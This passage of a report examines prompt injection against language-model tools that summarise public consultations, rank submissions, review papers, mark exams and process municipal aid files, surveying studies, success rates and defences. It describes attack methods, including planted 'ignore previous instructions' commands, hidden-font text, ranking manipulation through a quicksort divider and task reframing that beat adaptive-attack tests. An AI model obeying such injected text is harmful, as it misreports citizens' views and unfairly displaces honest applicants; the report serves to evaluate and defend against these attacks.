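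On LLaMA, the success rate of critical fake completions fell from 46.3% to 19.4%. The share of agreeing statements that flipped to disagreement fell from 64.2% to 21.5%, but 45.8% of ambiguous statements still moved. The success rate of overrides fell less, from 25.7% to 19.5% for supportive ones and from 28.7% to 21.2% for critical ones.

GPT-4.1 Nano barely improved. Attacks on it succeeded 24.6% to 34.0% of the time before training and 26.2% to 28.3% afterwards, so the attack that had been weakest succeeded slightly more often. OpenAI's security policies had limited the training set to 3,000 examples, but using 4,000 or 5,000 in further experiments did not help.

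The researchers tested the trained models on injection texts left out of training. But they wrote both the training and test texts themselves, using the same strategies, and did not adapt the attacks to the trained models. A respondent who could experiment with a trained model might find wording that works more often. Preference training still depends on wording, since the model has to respond differently to an injection than to an opinion.

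### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher of the 2025 experiment, repeats the test with seven models, including the original two and newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The attacks still worked. Supportive injections moved 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones to agreement. Critical injections moved 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones to disagreement. In every model, ambiguous statements changed more often than clear ones.

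The thesis also compares the policies in the test with the parties' 2024 manifestos. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks favouring those of left-wing, mostly pro-independence parties. If this holds elsewhere, two residents on opposite sides of an issue could use the same trick and get different results. The finding needs confirmation because it depends on another model's reading of the manifestos, many of which take no position on the questions.

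Gudiño-Rosero combined several defences on LLaMA 3.1 8B. Without them, 57.9% of statements had the wrong verdict under attack. A separate model that detects injections and deletes them reduced the share to 47.7%. Replacing each remaining opinion with a label and a short list of reasons reduced it to 41.6%. Finally, training the model to list every participant's position and work out the majority before writing reduced it to 20.2%.

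The detector caught 99.3% of the injections, but deleting them helped little, probably because LLaMA often misjudged the majority even among genuine opinions. Under the thesis's majority rule, 63.1% of its statements were wrong without any attack. Training it to count brought the largest improvement, and an untrained model that used a calculator for the tally also did fairly well, at 29.6%. However, the combined defence changed the verdict in about 15% of cases where there was no attack.

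Preference training did much worse in the thesis than in the 2025 paper, leaving 46% to 47% of statements with the wrong verdict even with two further defences added. The thesis uses different test questions and a different majority rule, so its result does not directly contradict the earlier 19.4%, but it shows how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the test.

Both studies tested only small models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, which developers have since superseded. Neither study used GPT-4o, the model that DSIT named for Consult in 2025, to write the statements. Larger models may follow injections less often and count better, so the percentages should not be applied to a current government tool. The greater weakness of ambiguous statements is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in seven models from six developers and has an explanation that does not depend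 on model size. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, which tests software for local government paperwork, also includes falsified summaries among its attacks.

### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

Some of the texts in these experiments are obvious injections that order the model to abandon its task. Others are close to ordinary political argument. A typical false-authority text claims that leading economists support a policy and adds that the consensus statement should reflect their judgment. People often make the first claim in debates, whether or not it is true. The second could be addressed to the model, but participants who know that someone will write a consensus statement might well say it to each other. Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could write something like their attacks without meaning to manipulate anything.

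Grammar does not separate injections from genuine opinions. The researchers tested a program that looks for commands and treats any text with more than one as an injection. It flagged 53.5% of the emotional appeals but only 10.8% of the texts that gave the model direct orders. It also found commands in 43.7% of the genuine opinions, because people often write to a government in commands such as "build more houses" or "stop raising taxes".

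A better test is who the writer is addressing and what they are asking for. Someone who writes "Close the high street" is asking the council to make a decision, which is what the consultation is for, whereas someone who writes an instruction to ignore the other responses is asking the summariser to misreport them. The detector in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis uses roughly this test. Its written policy allows emotional language, commands and even false arguments, unless they try to change the model's task or erase other people's opinions. The detector flagged none of the genuine opinions in the experiment.

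The same policy goes further than this distinction requires. It prohibits participants from mentioning AI and allows strong political language only if it does not demonise other views. Taken literally, the rule on AI would exclude many answers to Canada's consultation on AI strategy, as well as a letter from a resident who asks for a person to read it. The rule on demonising would let a detector delete an angry but sincere opinion. A public body that used such a policy would remove submissions for reasons that have little to do with prompt injection.

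Another test is to ask how the same text would affect a careful official. A moving letter about a child hurt by a car might persuade the official to support the closure, and it might deserve a prominent place in the summary. It would not make the official report that 620 opponents were supporters. If a letter has that effect on a model, the summary is wrong, even if the letter contains no instruction. The council can treat this as an error without knowing whether the writer meant harm, though a court deciding whether to fine the writer would need to know what they intended.

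In both studies, direct orders and claims that agreement is impossible generally worked better on untrained models than emotional appeals or false statistics. This is mildly reassuring, because the most effective texts were also the easiest to tell from honest opinions. But preference training on LLaMA removed most of the difference, and most strategies then succeeded between 16.4% and 20.3% of the time. As developers train models to ignore obvious commands, a larger share of successful attacks may look like ordinary argument, which a public body cannot delete without also deleting sincere submissions.

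## How one submission can steer a ranking

The resident also wants one of the 25 seats at the hearing. The council's software fills them by ranking all 1,000 responses according to how much each respondent could add to the discussion. A language model can score each response alone, compare responses two at a time, or rank a whole list in one prompt. The method affects how many other respondents an injection can harm.

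### Scoring each response alone

In pointwise ranking, the model scores one response per prompt, and ordinary code sorts the scores. An injected instruction to give full marks can raise only the resident's own score, because the prompt contains nobody else's response. If it works, the resident goes to the top, the person who would have come 25th loses their seat, and the other 24 keep theirs in the same order.

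A coarse scoring scale weakens the attack. If the model marks out of ten and gives full marks to 60 honest responses, the injection only puts the resident in a 61-way tie for 25 seats.

### Comparing responses in pairs

Pairwise ranking puts two responses in each prompt and has the model pick the better one. 1,000 responses make 499,500 pairs, and the resident's response is in 999 of them. The injection can't change the model's picks in the other pairs, but its effect on the final list depends on how the software combines the results.

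The software could run every comparison and count wins. An injection that wins all 999 of its comparisons puts the resident first and takes at most one win from each other response. The order of the others barely changes, so someone at the bottom of the shortlist again loses their place. The resident could instead try to help their own side by telling the model that this response should lose to any supporter of the closure and beat any opponent. That would have almost no effect, since no other response's total would change by more than one win.

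Half a million comparisons cost a lot, so a council might use a knockout instead. The software could divide the thousand responses into 25 groups of 40, pair them off within each group, drop the losers, and repeat until one is left in each group to take a seat. A response whose injection wins every comparison still takes only one seat, but it displaces the response that would otherwise have won its group. That could be the strongest of the thousand, which would have kept its seat under a count of wins.

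Quicksort, a common sorting method, can do far more damage. It picks one response as a divider, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately. The model never compares two responses on opposite sides of the divider. Suppose the resident's response is the first divider and contains an instruction to prefer any supporter's response to it, and to prefer it to any opponent's. The other 379 supporters would land above it and all 620 opponents below, so supporters would fill all 25 seats instead of the nine or ten that match their share of responses. The resident would finish 380th and miss the hearing, but might accept that. If the software picks its first divider at random, the resident's response has a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen. If it always starts with the first response it received, the resident can become the divider by replying first.

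### Ordering a list in one prompt

In listwise ranking, the model reads many responses in one prompt and writes out their order. A resident who injects an instruction into one response can therefore ask for any order, such as their own response first and every opponent's last. Nothing in the design limits the damage to the position of a single response.

If 1,000 responses are too many for one prompt, the software might ask the model to rank 50, keep the best 25, add the next 25 and repeat until it has gone through them all. A response whose injection keeps it in the top half each time stays in the prompt for every later round, including the last, which settles the shortlist. In each round, the injection could also push out any of the 25 new responses that the resident who wrote it dislikes.

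ThemeFinder's detail detection step, which checks responses in batches of 20 and flags the detailed ones, has a milder version of this weakness. An injection could get its own response flagged and prevent the other 19 from being flagged, but it could not change the flags in any other batch.

### Experiments with model rankers

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated and extended an experiment that Qian and colleagues published in 2025. They gave each model a search query with two or four passages, noted which passage it preferred, and added an injection to one it had not chosen. One injection told the model to pick the passage that contained it, and the other redefined what the model should count as relevant. The table shows how often the model put the injected passage first when the injection was at the end of the passage.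 Most cells are based on about 4,000 trials. The table omits the command's result for lists because Yin and colleagues had to reword the command for them.

| Model | Pairs, command | Pairs, new criteria | Best of four, command | Best of four, new criteria | List of four, new criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
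| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid lists |

Within a model family, larger models were usually easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Flan-T5, an older Google model, was the exception. It resisted both injections and still ranked passages fairly well, although it could not write out an ordered list. Yin and colleagues suspect that its design helps, because one component reads the whole input before a second starts to write. This resistance is a tendency measured in one model family, and it doesn't guarantee protection against an injection designed for that family.

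Attacks also tended to work better on short passages. Success rates were highest in a collection with passages of about 50 words and lower in a collection of arguments averaging 292 words. Many consultation responses are closer in length to the 50-word passages.

A second test measured damage to whole rankings of 100 passages, scoring each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well its top ten places held the most relevant passages. Injections cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 scored by plain keyword search. But the researchers put an injection in every irrelevant passage, which they admit an attacker could rarely do. The result might apply to a large organised campaign, but it is not an estimate of what one resident could achieve. The test also combined the model's choices only with a sorting method called heapsort, so it can't show how much safer counting wins would be.

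Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the council's in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, all in a single prompt, and added one sentence to one CV. One version of the sentence only praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The other was an instruction to rate the candidate above everyone else, whatever the CV contained.

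When all ten candidates had the same experience, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the injected CV up about four places, whether the injected sentence was a command or praise. The nine honest candidates therefore lost about four places between them. GPT-4o-mini moved the injected CV up 2.4 places for the command but only 0.6 for the praise. A recruiter would probably ignore the praise because it adds no qualification, and it contains no command for a filter to find.

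Better qualifications only partly protected honest candidates. In a pool of five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years, the command moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on DeepSeek and 2.6 on GPT-4o-mini. If the more experienced candidates normally filled the top five places, the others would average eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places would take one of them almost to the top.

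The advantage shrank as more candidates injected prompts, and on DeepSeek it came close to zero once about 80% of equally qualified candidates did so. The attack is therefore most useful when few people try it and the candidates are hard to tell apart. Both conditions are likely near the bottom of the council's shortlist, where dozens of sensible responses may compete for the last few places. Gudiño and colleagues likewise found that summaries of divided groups were the easiest to manipulate.

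### Are scores or comparisons safer?

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested models that judge the quality of answers and code. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. A plain order to give full marks succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-4 and 29.8% on Claude 3 Opus. Text that a search program had refined against the model raised those rates to 45.7% and 42.9%. The highest success rate was 73.8%, on a small Google model, though all of the models tested are now old.

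Maloyan and Namiot recommend having the model compare texts rather than score them, but their results do not separate the two methods well enough to support this. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same advice from earlier work, which found that adding short phrases to a text inflated its score more easily than it helped the text win comparisons. According to the survey, this is because a single all-purpose phrase is less likely to work when the model must compare two texts.

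That is hard to reconcile with success rates near 100% in the pairs that Yin and colleagues tested. The wording may account for the difference. A phrase that makes any text sound good can still lose to a better text, but the effect of a command to choose the passage containing it doesn't depend on the other text's merits. Yin and colleagues did not test scoring, so their work doesn't show which method is easier to attack. The firmer reason for a council to prefer separate scores is that an injection in one response cannot affect another response's score.

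### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

The closest well-documented parallel is scientific peer review, where people have planted text in papers that a model might score. Authors submit papers to a conference, reviewers rate them, and the ratings help decide which papers are accepted. Some reviewers now use a language model for part of the work, whether or not the rules allow it.

In June 2025, readers found papers on a public preprint server with hidden prompts asking language models for a positive review that did not highlight any negatives, according to *Publish to Perish* (2025). *Publish to Perish* also reports a small retest in which GPT-4o reviewed two papers containing the hidden text, five times each, with no clear effect. The model still listed weaknesses, and it had already rated the papers 8.3 and 8 without the prompt. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*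 (2025) reports an informal test in which the prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

The effect of an injection is hard to measure when a model already rates most papers highly. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple injections could push acceptance to 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers anyway. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. Even an increase that small can lift a paper from just below the acceptance threshold to above it.

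In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10. They ran 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, with and without an order to ignore previous instructions and give only a positive review. They hid the order with a doctored font that displays it as harmless words, such as a copyright notice. Text extraction reads the characters stored in the file and so picks up the order, but OCR would read only the displayed words.

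The results varied widely between models. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction raised between 63% and 69% of the lower-rated papers to 8 or above, depending on the conference. With GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 94% for one conference and 26% for another. With GPT-5.4, it was never more than 5%. GPT-5.4 also rates more strictly, so most papers needed a larger increase to reach 8, but the instruction raised its rating by any amount in only 7% to 13% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly resistant.

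This is good evidence that some newer models ignore a blunt, well-known command, but weaker evidence that they would resist a determined author, because the comparison between models used one fixed sentence at the start of each paper. When Li and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash, wording made the biggest difference. Moving the command to the end of the paper raised the success rate to 87% for one conference, while repeating it did not reliably help. Li and colleagues did not search for wording that would work on GPT-5.4.

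Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, responded with rules for authors and reviewers. ICLR classified hidden instructions to models as research misconduct for 2026, as Li and colleagues report. ICML ran two reviewer policies side by side that year. One broadly prohibited reviewers from using language models. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the other let them use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

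ICML also used prompt injection to catch reviewers who broke its rules. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the conference identified 398 of them this way and rejected their own submissions without review. The trap catches a reviewer only if their model follows the planted text, so the result shows that models in everyday use sometimes do. The paper does not count the reviewers whose models ignored the trap, so the rate is unknown. A model may also be more likely to follow an instruction that only leaves a trace in a review than one that reverses its verdict.

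### Exams, bids and grants

An Estonian experiment comes closest to scoring by a public body. Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers, and its Education and Youth Board gave researchers the essays from a 2024 trial exam. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could mark them. GPT-4.1 read each essay nine times, each time giving up to three points for a different part of the marking scheme.

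The researchers then ended each of 100 ninth-grade essays with a sentence telling the model to override its instructions and award full marks. The essays gained 6.43 points out of 27 on average. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16. Human markers had given that year group about 16 points on average, so a typical gain would take an average essay to more than 22. Splitting the marking into nine prompts did not help, because all nine contained the injected sentence. The prompt had no protection against injection. Karjus and colleagues propose that people always decide the final mark.

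Each document carries higher stakes in procurement. At a 2025 event in London, Matthew Sutton of the AI company Advai described a hypothetical scenario in which a bidder hides text that makes a model favour the bid or ignore its rivals, according to Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making*. An instruction to ignore rival bids could work only if those bids are in the same prompt as the one containing the instruction. This is more likely in procurement than in a consultation because a handful of bids may fit into one prompt and a buyer wants to compare them.

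Grant applications raise the same problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats each application as a document an adversary may control. Its proposed design converts applications to a standard form before the model reads them, and records signs of attempted injection as part of the evaluation. When a department sorts letters by urgency, a letter that is wrongly moved up the queue makes everyone it passes wait longer, even though there is no fixed number of places to award.

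### How far the evidence carries over to government

None of these experiments tested a ranker that a public body uses on citizen submissions. The attacks' success rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the model and the wording, so no single figure can be applied to a government system. A department could measure its own system's vulnerability by adding injections to old submissions, one at a time, and recording how far each altered submission rises and which others fall.

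The arithmetic of seats and comparisons does carry over, because it depends on which responses share a prompt, not on which model reads them. Some of the experimental patterns probably carry over too. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a plain command succeeded 63.4% of the time when the model judged which answers people would prefer, but 38.9% when it reviewed code. Deciding who would add most to a hearing is more like judging preferences, because it has no checkable answer.

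One advantage of a shortlist over a summary is that officials can read every response on it. If the resident's visible injection wins a seat, someone preparing for the hearing will probably open the response and find the instruction. They won't see whose place it took unless they also look at the responses that missed the shortlist. The quicksort attack would be harder to notice because the response that filled the hearing with supporters would itself rank 380th.

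## Defences that depend on recognising the attack

The council could try to make its software detect the resident's instruction. Developers often start with this approach because they can add a filter, mark the submissions in the prompt or switch to a better-trained model without redesigning the system. These defences are all wording-dependent. They stop many attacks, and the newest models resist far more than earlier ones, but an attack gets through whenever the filter or the model fails to recognise it.

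### Filters that classify text

A filter checks each submission for injections before the main model reads it. Many filters are classifiers, small language models trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. The classifier scores each submission, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest submissions.

Honest submissions vastly outnumber attacks, so a filter that wrongly blocks even a small share of them can block more honest text than attacks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, therefore compared filters at a threshold that blocks only one honest text in 1,000. At that threshold, the filter they trained caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, caught 9.4%.

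Suppose a national consultation draws 100,000 responses and 50 of them contain injections. At those rates, the better filter would catch about 33 attacks, miss 17 and block about 100 honest responses. Three in four of the responses it blocked would be honest. The real rates could be better or worse, because the benchmark consists of chatbot requests and standard test tasks rather than letters to government.

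### Markers around the submission

A developer can also show the model which part of the prompt came from the public. One way is to put delimiters, such as a pair of tags, before and after the submission and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. Datamarking puts a special character between the words throughout the submission, so that "the shop closed in May" becomes "the^shop^closed^in^May". Microsoft researchers introduced datamarking as one form of a technique they call spotlighting. In a related method, prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the operator's task after the submission so that the public's text does not come last.

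David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking data makes injection harder, and adds that even simple tags can help. But a respondent who knows the closing tag can type it partway through a submission, and the rest will appear to come from the operator. Software can prevent this by deleting the tag from incoming text or generating a new random tag for each prompt.

That precaution is structural because it prevents any submission from forging the markers. It guarantees only that the markers are in the right place, so the model may still follow an instruction between them.

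### Training the model to rank instructions

Some developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message ranks above the user's request, and both rank above documents and tool results. They give the model prompts in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks combining several known tricks still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two tests of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained this way.

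StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines markers with training. A separate program uses reserved markers to put the operator's instruction and the data into different sections of the prompt, and removes anything resembling those markers from the data. The developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Some of these examples have an instruction hidden in the data section, and the correct answer ignores it.

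SecAlign instead uses preference training to teach a model to favour answers to the operator's instruction over answers to the injected one. Gudiño and colleagues later used preference training for consensus statements. Meta SecAlign applies SecAlign's method to Meta's open models.

StruQ puts instructions in one slot and data in another, like the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection, but it relies on the model having learned from examples that it should usually ignore instructions in the data slot. An injection unlike those examples may still work. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gave models a usable separation between instructions and data.

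### A test on municipal casework

Jorge Cisneros-González, José Antonio Ondiviela García and Javier Sánchez-Soriano, of the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain, tested several of these defences on tasks that a council might give a model. Their study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, provides the evidence closest to government casework.

The researchers built an assistant for officers who process aid applications. It reads a form and its attachments, summarises them, extracts the main facts, routes the file to a team, and checks the application against the scheme's requirements. It then suggests whether the applicant is eligible, and an officer decides. The requirements came from three real municipal schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a grant for small businesses adopting digital tools, and emergency social aid. The assistant never handled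 live cases, and no officers took part.

Each attack had one of six objectives: to have an ineligible applicant proposed as eligible, get requirements falsely marked as met, falsify the summary, send the file to the wrong place, reveal the council's internal decision rules, or insert fraudulent payment or contact details. The researchers planted the attacks in five parts of the case file and wrote them in five styles, including direct commands and messages posing as an authority. They ran every combination on four inexpensive 2026 models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attack evaluations. They ran another 1,000 evaluations on honest files.

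There were five conditions. One had no defence, and another used datamarking. A third used delimiters and told the model to prioritise the operator's instructions over the applicant's text, which followed StruQ's layout but left out its fine-tuning. The fourth used a guardrail, a filter that screened the applicant's text before the model read it, and the last combined all three defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Each figure is based on 100 attacks, except those in the bottom row, which are based on 600.

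| Attack objective | No defence | Datamarking | Delimiters | Guardrail | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose as eligible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mark requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Misroute the file | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Reveal internal rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Insert payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
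| All objectives | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The combined defence (bottom row) cut the attack success rate from 15.8% to 2.3%, but almost all of the improvement came from three objectives. The guardrail reduced misrouting from 38% to 2%, while summary falsification stayed at 8%. Of the 14 attacks that beat the combined defence, 12 either falsified the summary or got requirements marked as met.

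A misrouting attack typically contained a command, such as to classify the file as a duplicate and send it to the archive, which the guardrail could recognise as out of place in an application. The successful attacks on summaries mostly substituted content. An attachment gave a plausible but false income or length of residence, and the model reported it instead of the figure on the official form, which the attack never altered. Attacks that ordered the model to change the record usually failed, or the summary mentioned the discrepancy.

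Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a provenance gap because none of the defences checked whether a value in the summary came from the official form or from text the applicant controlled. They offer this as a hypothesis and give reasons for caution. The evidence comes mainly from one objective with few successes, and the language model that judged the results tended to count some accurate summaries as falsified, so the 8% is an upper estimate. Requirement falsification shows the same flat pattern, but the judge agreed only moderately with people on those cases. Each figure is based on 100 attacks, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, including the rise from 0% to 5% for eligibility under the guardrail.

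The guardrail was also a simple set of rules, so a trained classifier might be better at detecting commands. It would probably be no better at detecting a false income, because a sentence stating a false income looks the same as a true one. A check that compares the summary with the official form would have a better chance of catching it.

#### What the defences cost honest applicants

The researchers counted an honest file as correctly handled only if the eligibility proposal, every criterion and every entry in the document checklist were right. With no defence, the assistant handled 80.5% of honest files correctly. The guardrail did not change this figure, and delimiters lowered it to 78.0%. Datamarking lowered it to 59.0%, probably because the extra characters made the text harder for the models to read. The combined defence, which included datamarking, also scored 59.0%.

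This makes the combined defence a poor choice for most councils. If ten of 1,000 applications contained attacks like those in the study, the combined defence would prevent, on average, less than one more successful attack than the guardrail alone. It would also introduce errors into more than 200 additional honest files. The study did not test the guardrail with delimiters but without datamarking, a combination that might have kept most of the protection with far fewer errors.

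#### How much harm an attack could do

The study also scored each successful attack from 0 to 4 for the harm it could cause if an officer acted on the output. Misrouting, the most successful attack, averaged 1.0. Eligibility attacks almost never worked but averaged 3.0, and fraudulent payment details and revealed rules each averaged 4.0. When the researchers weighted success by harm, payment details and revealed rules scored higher than misrouting.

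These scores describe potential harm and depend largely on the scale used. The scale assigns a 4 to any attack that inserts fraudulent payment details or reveals internal control rules, and a 1 to a routing error with no direct material consequence. A council might reasonably score its own cases differently, since an emergency aid application that ends up in an archive could leave a family without money for food. The ranking is still a reason not to choose a defence by its average success rate.

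#### Visible and hidden text

Attacks in visible text succeeded more often than hidden ones. Across all conditions, 12.5% of attacks succeeded when the injection was in the application's free text and 11.5% when it was in the body of an attachment, compared with 4.7% when it was in hidden text or metadata. Removing hidden text would therefore not stop the attacks that succeeded most often.

The low figure for hidden text may not apply to every system. The researchers gave the model a structured record of each attachment instead of a real PDF, with hidden text and metadata listed separately from the main content. Ordinary PDF extraction would not separate them, so the model might give all of it the same weight.

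The choice of model made as large a difference as the combined defence. Overall attack success ranged from 1.9% on the most resistant model to 15.1% on the least. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody reworded them after seeing what the guardrail caught.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can score well against a list of old attacks because it recognises those specific attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who respond to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get past a model's safety rules.

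In their automated attacks, a program proposed an injection, ran it against the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to write better versions. In some tests a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, and in others the researchers trained the attacking model through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that work. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

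Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised most of them above 90%:

- **Markers.** Fixed attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, often by presenting the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required.
- **Fine-tuning.** Attacks on Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Many of the successful texts imitated a system message in ordinary words, which StruQ's removal of reserved markers does not prevent.
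- **Filters.** Attacks beat PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time. A fourth filter, PIGuard, held out somewhat better, at 71%. Many of the texts that got through looked harmless, such as a note presenting a file deletion as routine company policy.

A defence called Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the submission. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software flags the submission as containing an instruction. Nasr and colleagues got past this check and made a model classify texts as spam or normal messages when it was supposed to label their sentiment. Their injection presented the new task as a way of interpreting the old one. This attack would be easy to adapt to a consultation.

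The high-street resident could try something similar by writing that anyone who asks for delivery bays accepts the closure in principle and counts as a supporter. The model would still return a valid label for every response. A filter would have difficulty telling the resident's sentence from an argument, and an official might too.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not how often a typical respondent would beat them. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and made repeated attempts, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score. Someone answering a consultation submits a response and usually sees no result until the report appears months later. Other adaptive tests were less one-sided. Narisetty and colleagues report that one attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign on one benchmark but 0.46 on another.

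Still, a determined campaigner could practise attacks on ThemeFinder's published code and on PromptGuard, which is free to download. Attackers also succeeded without automated tools. On a selected set of scenarios, the people in the competition, as a group, succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on attacks found by two automated tools, one with 7,132 working attacks and the other with 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. In its worst result, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on the smaller collection.

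The researchers think the first tool kept rewording the same few tricks, so its collection was less varied than its size suggested. The sample is small, and the 40 tasks were ones where the original model was already weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A department buying a reading agent should therefore ask a supplier how many different kinds of attack it has tested, and how recently, rather than rely on the total number of attacks.

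### How well newer models resist

Companies have kept training their models against stronger attacks, and the results have improved. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the reports on safety and testing that accompany new models. One common measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts in the same scenario succeeds. The table gives that figure for several 2026 models.

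| Model | Source of the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's Opus 5 card | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's Opus 5 card | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's Opus 5 card | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% |

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card, including a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5. According to TechFeed, the test covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. In a separate test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios, according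 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the model with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two companies' cards, so the other rows are not directly comparable either. A buyer can conclude that both companies' models improved, but not that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

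OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacking model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which learned to find weaknesses through self-play. The share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. For attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, the share reached 99.99%. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so these tests may partly measure how well the model learned to resist that particular attacker. Gray Swan's 8.5% is a better guide to attacks from other sources.

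The Gemini result comes from Gray Swan's own testing. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other extreme, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

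Both of those models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Public bodies may prefer such models because they can then keep citizens' letters on their own systems. But the models might be much less resistant to injection, so public bodies should test their resistance before choosing one.

#### What the figures leave out

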